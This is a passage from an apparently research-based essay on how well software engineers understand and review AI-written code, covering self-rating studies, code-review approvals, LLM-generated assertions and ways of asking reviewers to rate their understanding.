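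These students illustrate the gap between working code and understanding, but they are poor examples of the illusion of explanatory depth because they didn't claim to understand much. They may have rated their understanding lower than they otherwise would have, because they took the survey after the comprehension questions, which could have shown them what they didn't know. Someone who judged the first student's understanding only by the 13 passed tests would have overrated it more than the student did.

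The website experiment provides the clearest numerical evidence besides that of Oertel and colleagues. Students' ratings of how well they understood their code accounted for about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores, equivalent to a correlation of nearly 0.6. Their ratings of how easily they could extend the code had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with how well they extended it.

Balepur and colleagues conclude that students were generally able to predict their performance. The results support resolution, but the correlations would be the same if every student had rated themselves 0.3 too high on the 0-to-1 scale. The analysis also combines both groups. Students with the chatbot generally rated their understanding higher and scored higher, so some of the correlation may reflect which tool a student used rather than a finer sense of what they understood.

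People who judged their own understanding accurately did not necessarily act on it. Students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent for future tasks. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". In the fault-finding experiment, screen recordings showed no obvious difference between how people checked their AI-assisted programs and their self-written ones, although the model had saved them about ten minutes.

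### The missing experiment

Four experiments recorded people's judgements of their own understanding or learning, but none used the rate, explain, re-rate procedure, so they did not test whether engineers show the illusion of explanatory depth for AI-built systems. The closest comparison is Krüger and Hebig's interviews, in which developers' ratings fell, but those interviews were about systems from before AI assistants.

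Participants had the code in front of them while they looked for planted faults, so this test can't replace asking them to explain the code. A person who rates her understanding at 5 may mean that she can work out what the program does by reading it, and a test with the code visible is a fair check of that rating. She might still be unable to explain the program from memory to a colleague during an outage. Rozenblit and Keil thought that people confuse these two abilities when they can see a device's parts, and the fault-finding test can't detect that confusion.

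The design would need little change to test for the illusion. After giving their first ratings, some participants would write step-by-step explanations of their self-written and AI-assisted programs, while others would copy out an unrelated paragraph. Everyone would then rate both programs again. If AI made the illusion worse, explaining would lower the ratings of AI-assisted programs more than those of self-written ones, and copying would not produce the same difference.

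Someone would also need to grade the explanations, because a drop in ratings might only reflect a general loss of confidence. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes one way to do this for programmers working with coding agents, using separate rubrics for their understanding of the process and of the solution.

### Small programs, students and older models

Participants in the fault-finding experiment could read an entire program in a couple of minutes, and most understood it well. It is harder to overrate one's understanding of a program that short because there is little to miss. The favourable results for self-ratings may not hold for a large production system, though none of these experiments shows that they fail there.

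Both the website and Copilot experiments used students, who may have had little experience of maintaining a system for years and discovering what they had misunderstood. But professional experience didn't clearly help in the fault-finding test. After adjusting for self-rated proficiency, people with more years of experience were slightly slower to find faults. The sample was small and mixed, so this is weak evidence about senior engineers.

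The models in these experiments are also much less capable than the coding agents engineers use now. Oertel and colleagues ran a compressed version of the open model Qwen3-32B on their own hardware with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Given only the description of the grade calculator, it failed all ten of the researchers' trial attempts, so participants who used it for that problem probably had to find and fix its mistakes. Five people said that their own errors while programming had later helped them see where faults might be. A better model would spare engineers that work, but it would also give them fewer chances to learn how the code behaves. It might also write code closer to what they expect, which would make the program easier to understand. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

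Reviewers often read code that neither they nor their AI assistant wrote. The unseen program is the closest of the three conditions to this. People found only two-thirds of its faults and marked 17 correct lines as wrong. They had no memories of writing or prompting it, and such memories may be what made their other self-ratings fairly accurate. The researchers didn't ask them to rate their understanding of the unseen program, so the evidence in favour of self-ratings doesn't extend to the condition most like reviewing somebody else's change.

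## What an engineer's approval shows about understanding

Suppose a colleague asks the coding agent for a function that retries failed card payments. The engineer responsible for payments receives it as a pull request, a proposed change that she must review before the team merges it into the shared code. She sees forty new lines, a green tick beside every automated test, and the agent's own summary, according to which the function safely retries a failed payment up to three times. After reading for a few minutes, she is sure about the loop that counts the attempts, but less sure what happens if the connection to the payment company drops halfway. She feels confident enough overall to approve the change, and the system stores her name, the time and the word "approved".

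The record does not include her doubt about the connection. If a customer later pays twice and someone looks up the change, they will find the same approval they would have found if she had understood all of it.

### Five identical approvals

This last step loses information. With a threshold of 0.6, all five engineers in the invented panel rate themselves highly enough to approve the change, but only A and C score at least 0.6 on the test.

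The ratings ranked the engineers almost correctly, but the approvals are all the same, so a team lead who sees only approvals can't tell A from E. The lead also can't correct for overrating, because an approval isn't a number that can be adjusted. Someone who had the ratings and knew from earlier tests that this panel overrates itself by 0.26 could subtract that from each one, which would leave A at 0.64, B and C at 0.54, D at 0.44 and E at 0.34. Only A would then pass, which is unfair to C, but nobody who falls short would get through.

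How much an approval reveals about understanding depends on how often people who don't understand a change decline to approve it. All five engineers in the panel approved, but only two met the standard, so the lead learned nothing from the approvals. Suppose that in a larger group, 40 of 100 reviewers understand a change well enough, and all 40 approve it. If 54 of the other 60 also approve it, 43% of the approvals come from people who understand. If only 15 of the 60 do, the figure is 73%. Each approval looks the same in both cases, and the only way to find out which applies is to test some of the reviewers.

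### What the word might mean

An engineer who approves a change may mean that she has read it, that it works, that she can explain it, or that she accepts responsibility for it. Any of these can be true without the others. She could read all forty lines without seeing why each retry has to carry the same reference number, which lets the payment company recognise a repeat. She could know that the function passes its tests without having read it. She could also accept responsibility for code she has never opened, as the head of a department does for other people's work. Accepting responsibility commits her to act if something goes wrong, but it doesn't show what she knows now.

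Experienced developers differ in which meaning they stress. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects statements by several well-known ones. Armin Ronacher takes responsibility for every line as if he had written it himself, and says he still reviews every line. Simon Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works. Mitchell Hashimoto insists on a thorough manual review before AI-written code ships. Another statement reads, "These days I don't read much code anymore." Developers with any of these habits could approve the same change and leave identical records.

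Organisations often want an approval mainly so that somebody is accountable. Practitioners surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected people to keep reviewing AI-generated code, and some gave legal exposure as a reason. The paper observes that tools can take over part of the judging but can't bear responsibility, so the human reviewer stays formally accountable even when a tool has made part of the judgement. An approval can therefore make the reviewer accountable for a change whether or not she understood it.

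Some open-source projects make the human contributor responsible for understanding the work as well as for checking and maintaining it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. A rule that requires understanding gives people a reason to understand what they submit, but a contributor who overrates her understanding will believe that she has complied.

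The author's understanding used to be another safeguard, because a reviewer who followed only half of a change could reasonably assume that the person who wrote it followed the rest. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly practitioner articles, on the loss of understanding in AI-assisted development. One of these practitioners warns that with AI the assumption "is no longer safe". The colleague who had AI write the payment function may have skimmed it because he expected a careful review. If the reviewer trusts that he checked it, the function can be approved with both their names on the record when neither of them understands it.

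Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about what makes an AI-authored pull request worth reviewing. Respondents did not reject such changes outright, but they wanted a limited scope, reasons specific to the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Because these are survey answers, they may reflect what reviewers intend to do more than what they do. Still, the list makes sense if reviewers are looking for signs that a human has thought about the change. A well-written description used to be such a sign, but an agent can now produce one in seconds.

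### Judging assertions that AI wrote

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that AI has removed an automatic check on programmers' understanding. A programmer working without AI on unfamiliar code had to understand it before she could change it successfully. When an AI-generated change has already passed its tests, its reviewer has no such check and must judge for herself whether she understands the code. Spinellis cites the illusion of explanatory depth as a reason to doubt that judgement. He also thinks that faulty code from a language model is harder to catch because the model produces whatever looks most plausible.

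The old check was never complete, since developers have long pasted in snippets and used libraries they only half understood. Spinellis argues his case but doesn't test it. If he is right, we should expect reviewers to accept plausible mistakes while feeling sure of themselves, which an experiment can test.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The assertions in this experiment described what a function's result should look like. Some researchers have proposed that developers review assertions like these instead of the whole program, because the assertions are much shorter.

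Each participant judged ten assertions in an online survey. For each one, they saw a function, its description and sometimes a comment explaining the assertion, and were told to assume that the function was correct. They decided whether the assertion was correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error for at least one right answer.

One function takes two lists and returns the elements they share, in order and without duplicates. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it should return a single 1. The incorrect assertion computes the expected result from the first list without removing duplicates, so it requires two 1s and fails when the function correctly returns one. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% judged it correctly, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it was wrong.

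That was the most extreme of the 26 functions, but the overall results lean the same way.

| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants judged them accurately | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when the judgement was right | 103.4 s | 123.0 s |
| Average time when the judgement was wrong | 108.4 s | 97.1 s |

Tossing a coin would have caught about as many of the incorrect assertions. Yet average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14, whether the assertion was correct or incorrect and whether the judgement was right or wrong. However the confidence scale is converted to accuracy, a rating of about 4 can't correspond to both 74% and 49%.

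A participant's approval was only weak evidence that an assertion was correct. Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Given equal numbers of each, 59% of the accepted assertions would be correct, which is only a little better than the 50% expected without review. If an agent got nine out of ten assertions right and reviewers behaved in the same way, 93% of the accepted assertions would be correct, just three percentage points more than without review.

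People who wrongly accepted an assertion took about 26 seconds less than people who caught the mistake. Hurrying may have caused some of the errors, or people who suspected a fault may have spent extra time confirming it. A follow-up study, in which ten developers talked through five assertions each, fits the second explanation. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked out a counterexample, mostly to confirm what they already suspected. A reviewer who suspects nothing has little reason to look for a counterexample.

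The experiment included no human-written assertions for comparison, so it doesn't show that people trust these assertions because AI wrote them. Finding a flaw in a logical statement may just be harder than agreeing with a sound one. Participants also didn't accept everything. For a function that matches brackets, 82% spotted the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one. Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to study comments, and they analysed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only after noticing how large it was, so the experiment needs repeating. They found no sign that experience or skill in Python made people more accurate, which counts against Spinellis's expectation that junior programmers are more at risk.

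All the functions were short exercises from HumanEval, a collection OpenAI built to test code-writing models, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the assertions. Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones could be subtler, and it is unknown whether people would catch a larger share of them. An engineer reviewing real code can also run it. The results are relevant to approval because the reviewer has to give a verdict. But confidence in a verdict differs from a rating of one's own understanding, so the results don't contradict the experiments in which self-ratings of AI-assisted code were fairly informative.

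### The summary beside the code

The agent's summary may not help the engineer reviewing the payment function. Kaufman and colleagues found that comments made no significant difference to accuracy overall, even when they described the assertion exactly, although the researchers had recorded a prediction beforehand that comments would help. People who saw an exact comment took about 20 seconds longer than people who saw none.

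Incomplete comments were worse. One such comment, for the function that finds shared elements, says that the result is sorted and contains elements from both lists, but not that each element may appear only once. Participants who saw incomplete comments were significantly less accurate than those who saw exact ones, and more confident than those who saw none (4.25 against 3.99). The difference in confidence is about a twentieth of the scale, and the researchers did not find it for comments that were wrong in other ways. They ran several comparisons without adjusting for the number, and the accuracy result (p = 0.037) might not remain significant after an adjustment. The evidence for the confidence result is stronger (p = 0.005).

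It is harder for a reader to notice what a comment leaves out than to check what it says against the code. The summary of the payment function mentions three attempts and uses the word "safely". Both may be accurate, but the summary doesn't mention whether a retry can charge the customer again.

Earlier research on explainable AI, which tries to make a model's decisions understandable to the people they affect, had found something similar. Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in this field in 2021. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who had seen explanations of a model's decisions felt they understood the model but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, adds that people consistently lowered their ratings of their understanding once they had to apply it.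 Ratings can fall for other reasons when people give them twice, so the poor predictions are stronger evidence.

A later experiment, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), distinguished what explanations stated from what they left out. Participants found an explanation easiest to understand when they had grasped the stated information well but misjudged the unstated part. This happened with a picture of the boundary between a model's possible decisions, whereas people found a description of the model's internal structure hard to understand and still not detailed enough. How easy an explanation felt was therefore a poor guide to whether people knew what it left out.

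Explanations can also improve people's tested understanding, as they did in several studies listed in the 2022 survey. In one, explanations that exposed a model's workings did this without significantly changing how well people felt they understood the model. But *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites research in which incorrect explanations led people to adopt flawed reasoning even when the AI's advice was right, and they kept using that reasoning after they stopped working with the AI. A reviewer who rightly approves a function, but for a wrong reason given in its summary, might reuse that reasoning in her next review.

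### Twice as many reviews

Participants in the assertion experiment spent nearly two minutes on a single line of code. Reviewers at work may not have that long, especially where AI writes most of the code, as Anthropic reports is the case at Anthropic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

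The company reached its target after ten months. Compared with early 2025, the total number of pull requests was by then 3.1 times as high, while the number of people reviewing them was only 1.5 times as high. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a human | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
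| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, but the company's pull requests tripled, so each reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. Among the changes that a human reviewed, the share without any written comment rose from roughly 56% to 69%.

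An engineer may read a change carefully and still approve it without a comment. The change may have been simple, or the two engineers may have discussed it in person. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure understanding or reading time. But a reviewer with twice as many changes to read, each typically longer than before, would need much more time to read them as closely, and almost all the additional reviews were approvals without comments. So an approval from the end of the study is probably weaker evidence of understanding than one from the beginning, although nobody can say by how much.

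The decline extended beyond code that the company labelled as AI-authored. Pull requests with that label were just as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, but they drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to merging. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers similarly went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. Reviewers seem to have treated AI-authored changes with at least as much care as others, while having less attention to give to all changes.

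The company did not see a surge of faults, and the shares of pull requests that developers merged and later reversed stayed roughly flat. This is some evidence that approving code with less scrutiny does no immediate damage, perhaps because the automated reviewers caught problems. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and any loss of maintainability. The measures would also miss a loss of understanding, which does no harm until somebody has to change or repair the code. The evidence also comes from only one company, and an unusually favourable one for AI, with no limits on what engineers could spend on the tools.

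Many accounts in Tavantzis and colleagues' review are consistent with this. Practitioners write about approving changes they haven't fully read, and about code that works and passes its tests although nobody on the team can explain it. One says that AI-written pull requests look more polished, which inclines him to think they are fine. People who write articles about losing their understanding of code are likely to be worried about it already, and the researchers deliberately avoid reporting how common any of these experiences is. The review is therefore useful for showing how engineers can approve code without understanding it, but not for estimating how often they do.

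Engineers disagree about what to do. Those interviewed for *What Should I Do?* (2026) wanted an AI tool to propose a plan first, then deliver its work in self-contained pieces that a person could review one at a time. The paper questions whether people can keep up with the current volume. By contrast, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." That policy carries obvious risks, but it does prevent people from mistaking a hurried approval for understanding.

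### Layers that engineers already trust

StrongDM's rule sounds reckless only if somebody understood the code before, and the consultant Stephan Schmidt argues that nobody did. In *You Already Live in an Illusion. Get Over It* (Schmidt, 2026), he replies to senior developers who tell him they can't ship code they don't understand that they have done so their entire careers. Most Python programmers couldn't describe the low-level instructions that the interpreter runs. Developers who query a database don't know how its planner will rewrite the query, because that depends on statistics they never see. He says developers trust these layers because the layers are stable and fail in familiar ways.

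Schmidt recalls managing developers in 2008 who spent a lot of time tuning Java's garbage collector, which frees memory a program no longer needs. There were books and conference talks about it, and companies paid consultants tens of thousands of euros for advice. Then the collectors improved, computers got faster, and most developers stopped thinking about it. He expects the same to happen with AI-written code. He accepts that today's agents make bad mistakes, such as building an application without any login check, but thinks these will become rarer and more predictable. He thinks developers are really defending their control over a system, which they can keep by reviewing a written specification instead of the code.

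Much of this is right, and Keil's account of scientists, who depend on specialists for most of what they use, leads to a similar conclusion. No reviewer who approves a change means that she could explain it down to the movement of electrons, and a standard that required this would rule out all software. Understanding always stops at some level, and the open question is whether the payment function belongs below it, alongside the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions.

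The definition of the programming language specifies what each program must do, and the compiler may choose any instructions that do it. A request to retry failed payments leaves much more open, including whether a payment has failed if the payment company never replied. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues notes that language models fill such gaps with assumptions. The agent had to treat the missing reply as a failure or as something else, and an engineer who reads only the request can't tell which it did.

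Millions of programs have also gone through the same compiler, which applies the same rules to each of them, so somebody else has probably already run into any fault that would affect the payments team. Coding agents have many users too, but an agent can answer the same request with different code on different days, and its record on other functions is only an average. Even if 98% of an agent's functions are sound, the reviewer still has to find out whether this one is.

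When a compiler does go wrong, the people who maintain it can explain why. Schmidt's account depends on such specialists. He grants that abstractions leak, meaning that details of the lower layer sometimes cause trouble above it, and that specialists must remain to deal with this. Tavantzis and colleagues make the same point about teams, where one person's ignorance is harmless as long as a colleague can fill the gap. In Schmidt's forecast, the specialists will work at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They may know a great deal about the model, but they have never seen this team's payment function, so nobody understands it if the team doesn't.

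Tests can justify relying on code that no one has read, provided that they would fail if the code were wrong. Suppose the agent wrote the function on the assumption that a payment without a reply took no money, and then wrote the tests on the same assumption. The tests will all pass, even though customers will be charged twice. Tests written from an independent statement of what the function must do are much stronger evidence. But somebody still has to judge whether they capture that statement, and the 86 programmers found it very difficult to judge short statements about what code should do. Reviewing specifications instead of code, as Schmidt suggests, leaves less to read, but engineers still need to understand what they are approving.

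If agents became reliable enough, and teams had precise specifications and independent checks, the code agents write could become another layer that engineers sensibly ignore. Schmidt predicts, by analogy with the garbage collector, that this will happen within about five years. The analogy is imperfect because the garbage collector had the same job in every program, whereas each new feature has its own requirements.

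### When a partial grasp is enough

Engineers already insist on more understanding for some decisions than for others. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a software conference in July 2026. The group agreed that the depth of checking should depend on how uncertain a decision is and how much it would cost to change later. One participant was willing to accept things he didn't fully understand if he could estimate that the "blast radius" (the extent of the possible damage) was limited. The report doesn't claim to be a formal study, and most of the participants who described their jobs were academics, but it suggests that at least some experienced people regard approval without full understanding as ordinary and defensible.

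The practitioners whom Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed draw similar lines. They would accept a shallow grasp of a prototype that the team will soon throw away, but want a person to keep firm ownership of logins, payments, data deletion and changes to a database's structure. The length of a change is a poor guide to whether a shallow grasp is enough. A new layout for an internal page might run to hundreds of lines, but anyone can see if it looks wrong and the team can undo it in a minute. Changing the retry limit in the payment function takes one line but still calls for firm ownership.

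An estimate of the damage can be unreliable, because making it also takes understanding. An engineer might approve a short script that draws a chart without noticing that it has write access to the live customer database. If she overrates her understanding of the script, she will probably also overrate her understanding of what it can reach. A team can avoid depending on her judgement by giving the script read-only access to a copy of the data. That limit holds whether or not she understands the code, so she can reasonably approve it after a quick look.

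The payment function can't be limited in this way, because its purpose is to take money from customers. The engineer doesn't need to understand all of it. She can rely on a widely used library for the encryption and on the tests for the counting of attempts. But she does need to know what the function treats as a failure, whether the payment company will recognise a repeated request, and what happens to the order after the third attempt. If she doesn't know these things and no independent test checks them, she isn't ready to approve the change, however well she feels she understands it.

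## Changing how people are asked to rate themselves

Before the payment function goes live, a team lead might ask its reviewer, "Do you understand this change?" She has to decide for herself what "understand" means and how much of it is enough. Researchers have tried several ways of asking that keep the self-rating but change what people think about before they give it. For the payment function, the lead's question could take any of these forms:

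| Format | What the lead asks |
|---|---|
| Anchored scale | Here are a vague, a middling and a thorough explanation of a different change. On that scale, how well could you explain this one? |
| Parts | How well do you understand how the retry loop, the reference number and the payment company's reply work together? |
| Explain, then rate | Write down each step from the first failed payment to the last attempt, and how each causes the next. How well do you understand the change? |
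| How, not why | Instead of listing your reasons for approving the change, explain how it prevents a second charge. How well do you understand it? |
| Delay | It is an hour since you closed the code. Without reopening it, how well could you explain it? |
| Question by question | What does the function do if the connection drops? How likely is your answer to be right, from 0 to 100%? |

A new rating format can lower ratings without making them more accurate. Suppose it moves an engineer's rating from 6 to 4. If her explanation deserves a 4, her rating is now correct, but if it deserves a 6, the format has introduced an error. Telling these cases apart requires testing her, and most experiments on these formats recorded only the ratings.

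### Showing what each rating means

An anchored scale comes with sample explanations of different depths. The crossbow training used one for household devices, and *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) adapted the method for political policies, using immigration reform as the example. Participants were not later asked to rate the crossbow or immigration reform, so they could not learn the answers from the samples.

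A software team would need to take the same care. If engineers were rating their understanding of the payment function, the sample explanations might describe code that resets passwords. A 1 would be "it emails the user a link", and a 4 would add that the code creates a random token, stores it and puts it in the link. A 7 would also explain that the token expires after an hour and that the code deletes it once someone has used it, so the link can't work twice.

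None of these studies compared anchored and unanchored scales for the same items, so the nearest comparison is between studies. Undergraduates who rated photographs of whole devices for Zemla and Corral, without seeing sample explanations, gave an average of 5.37 out of 7. Wilson's undergraduates had seen the crossbow samples, and their first ratings averaged 4.12. Anchors may lower ratings by more than a point, but the two lists of devices overlapped only in part and the scales had different labels.

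Anchors don't remove the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil, Wilson, and Fernbach and colleagues all trained participants on the scale, and ratings still fell after participants explained something. A reviewer can see from a sample what a thorough explanation contains and still misjudge whether she could write one.

Anchoring the scale with sample explanations makes a self-rating easier to check. If an engineer writes an explanation, a colleague can grade it against the same samples, so her rating and her mark are on the same scale. The team then doesn't need a formula to convert a self-rating of 6 into a percentage.

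### Asking about the parts

In *Missing the Trees for the Forest* (2010), Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Jeffrey Zemla asked some people how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others how well they understood how the pen's parts enable it to work. According to Zemla and Corral, people gave lower ratings when the question mentioned parts, and those ratings changed less after people tried to explain.

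Zemla and Corral describe the people who heard about parts as better calibrated, which here means that their two ratings agreed more closely. Someone who gives herself a 3 both before and after explaining is wrong both times if her explanation deserved a 5. The result fits the idea that the usual question makes people think of function, and it shows that the wording lowers ratings, but not that the lower ratings are closer to what people know.

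Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found a similar effect when they asked students to rate their understanding of the physical workings, even though all the students had already seen sample explanations that anchored the scale.

Alter and colleagues thought the illusion arises because people think too abstractly when they judge how well they understand something concrete. To test this, they asked some people to explain why they do everyday things, such as getting dressed or backing up a computer, and others to explain how. Explaining why was meant to make people think abstractly, and explaining how was meant to make them think concretely. Everyone then rated their understanding of devices and explained them in the usual way. The illusion was smaller among those who had explained how they do everyday things.

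But according to Zemla and Corral, the exercise did not affect people's first ratings. The difference must therefore have come from the second ratings, which fell less in the concrete group. A lead who used this exercise as a warm-up could expect the reviewer to give the same rating as without it.

Zemla and Corral suggest two reasons why the first ratings didn't change. Explaining how to drive a car means describing a procedure, which may not make anyone think about engines. Participants had also read a detailed explanation of a ballpoint pen during training, which may already have made clear what kind of understanding the question was about.

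The parts question is easy to use in a code review because only the wording changes, but the person asking must know which parts matter. The lead who wrote the version in the table had already realised that the reference number matters, and a reviewer who reads the question learns that too. If she then looks at the code again before answering, she may gain more from the hint than from the change in her rating.

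### Explaining before rating

In the standard experiment, people rate their understanding before and after explaining, so that researchers can measure how far the rating falls. A team that only wants the more accurate rating could ask for the explanation first and the rating afterwards. The request should be as demanding as the one Wilson gave her students, which was to "tell as complete a story as you can, with no gaps."

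Writing an explanation for every change would take a lot of time. Wilson describes a quicker version from a 2016 study by Johnson and colleagues, in which people only reflected on how well they could explain a device. Their ratings of their own understanding fell, but by less than the ratings of people who wrote an explanation. Reflection lowered ratings more for complex devices, such as a vacuum cleaner, than for simple ones, such as Velcro. That would be useful if people overrate themselves most on complex things, but the larger drop might only mean that a vacuum cleaner seems more daunting once somebody thinks about it.

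It is less clear whether people rate themselves more accurately after explaining. In the bicycle study, people's second ratings matched their errors no better overall than their first ratings did. Wilson's results are mixed. She asked students what percentage of the possible information they had produced, and whether they had included all the big, important parts. In her first experiment, students' ratings fell further when they thought their explanations were less complete, and when research assistants counted fewer causal links in them. *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation* (Wilson and Marsh, 2023) had already found the same.

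In Wilson's second experiment, with 133 students, only the students' own impressions predicted the fall; the number of causal links did not, once the analysis allowed its effect to differ between students. So ratings given after an explanation seem to depend on how complete the explanation felt, and perhaps less on how complete it was. A reviewer could write a fluent account of the payment function, forget the dropped connection, and feel more confident than before.

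### Whether the correction spreads and lasts

Explaining a change would be a better use of a reviewer's time if it also made her more realistic about her understanding of other changes, and if that effect lasted. Wilson's thesis tested both. Students also lowered their ratings for devices they hadn't explained, as in Meyers and colleagues' experiments, and their ratings were still lower after 7 to 10 days.

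When the students came back, Wilson told them to rate their current understanding without trying to recall their earlier answers. They then explained half the devices.

| Device in the first session | Rating on return | Rating after explaining | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated and explained | 3.13 | 2.93 | 0.20 |
| Rated only | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.34 |
| Not included | 2.91 | 2.82 | 0.09 |

The first two falls were statistically significant, but the third was not. Wilson suggests that students may have been so cautious about the new devices that their ratings had little room to drop. She also found that the students who had thought their explanations were least complete regained the most confidence during the week.

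When the students returned a week later, their ratings didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of device. They rated the devices they had explained no lower than those they hadn't. They seem to have kept a general caution about household devices, although the averages could hide individual students who had learned something specific about locks or zippers. A reviewer who applies the same caution to every change will give lower ratings, but she won't be any better at identifying which changes she understands least.

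Between the two sessions, 22 of the 133 students looked up how at least one of the devices works. Wilson left out their ratings of those devices because the students now knew more. There was no comparison group, so some might have looked them up anyway, perhaps because rating a freezer had made them curious. Looking up a device is more useful than lowering a rating, because an engineer who finds a gap in her explanation and fills it no longer needs the lower rating.

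### Asking how instead of why

Reviewers often have to justify their decisions, but they can give reasons without knowing much about how the thing they're reviewing works. Fernbach and colleagues compared asking people for reasons with asking them to explain how something works, using policies such as a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions.

In their first experiment, 198 Americans recruited online rated their understanding of six policies, including how well they understood the impact of imposing unilateral sanctions on Iran. After they explained how two of the policies work, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45. Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongly for or against), the average for those who gave their opinion both before and after explaining fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

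The second experiment had 112 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check. Some explained how a policy works, while others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Listing reasons lowered ratings a little, mainly among people who couldn't think of any, though later summaries often report that only explaining lowered them. Explaining lowered ratings significantly more, and repetition can't account for the difference because both groups rated themselves twice and wrote something in between.

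Fernbach and colleagues think reasons are easier to give because people can draw on values, hearsay and general principles. A reviewer asked why she approves the payment function could truthfully say that the tests pass, the code is tidy and customers have been complaining about failed payments, all without knowing what happens when the connection drops. If she were asked how the function prevents a second charge, she would have to mention the reference number or notice that she can't. But the experiment did not test what people knew about the policies, so it shows only that asking "how" lowers ratings more than asking "why".

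The study became well known mainly for its claim about opinions. In the second experiment, participants who explained the mechanism became more moderate, while those who listed reasons didn't. In a third experiment, participants could give a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned for or against the policy. Among people with the strongest initial opinions, those who had explained the mechanism were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

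In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the second and third experiments in preregistered studies with larger samples. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining how a policy works, but their opinions did not become more moderate, and explaining did not have the expected effect on their donations.

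The part that failed may matter more to a software team than the part that held up, because the lead wants a reviewer who doubts her understanding to act on that doubt, for example by asking the code's author a question or withholding approval. A reviewer who discovers a gap in her understanding has more obvious ways to act on it than someone who discovers one behind a political opinion. Still, a team that introduces a "how" question should check whether it changes decisions as well as whether it lowers ratings.

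### Rating after a delay

Better evidence on accuracy comes from research on judgements of learning, people's predictions of whether they will remember something later. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of unrelated words, such as "lamp" and "river". For each pair, they predict how likely they are to recall the second word when they see the first, and then they take the test. Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky reported in 1991 that people were far better at predicting which pairs they would recall and which they would forget when they made each prediction a few minutes after studying the pair instead of immediately.

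This is an improvement in resolution. Immediately after studying a pair, a person still has it in mind, so every pair seems easy. A few minutes later she has to search her memory, and whether she finds the word is good evidence of whether she will find it again. Later experiments showed that the delay helps mainly if she sees only the first word when she makes her prediction, since she doesn't have to search her memory if she sees both.

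Code is more like a text than a list of word pairs. In a 2003 study by Keith Thiede and Mary Anderson, people read several texts, rated how well they understood each one and took a test on them. Those who summarised the texts after a delay were better at judging which ones they had understood than those who summarised each text straight after reading it. This would suggest asking engineers to explain the code briefly, some time after reading it, before they rate their understanding.

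The reviewer of the payment function usually rates her understanding seconds after reading the code, while it is still on the screen. This resembles predicting whether she will remember a pair of words while both are visible. If she closed the change, worked on something else for an hour and then tried to describe what happens after each failed attempt, she might find that she remembers the loop but not what happens when the connection drops.

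Waiting an hour before each approval would slow a team down, but a reviewer with several changes could read them all and then rate them in the same order. Nobody seems to have tested this with code. The research also concerns what people will remember, and an engineer with the code open doesn't need to remember it. Her delayed rating would probably be a better guide to whether she could explain the function during an outage than to whether she could work it out by rereading it.

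### One confidence estimate for each question

A global rating combines everything a reviewer knows about a change into one number. The engineer could instead answer four questions about the payment function and say how likely each answer is to be right.

| Question | Her confidence | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many times does it try? | 95% | Right |
| Which replies count as a failed payment? | 80% | Right |
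| What happens to the order after the last attempt? | 65% | Wrong |
| What happens if the connection drops? | 60% | Wrong |

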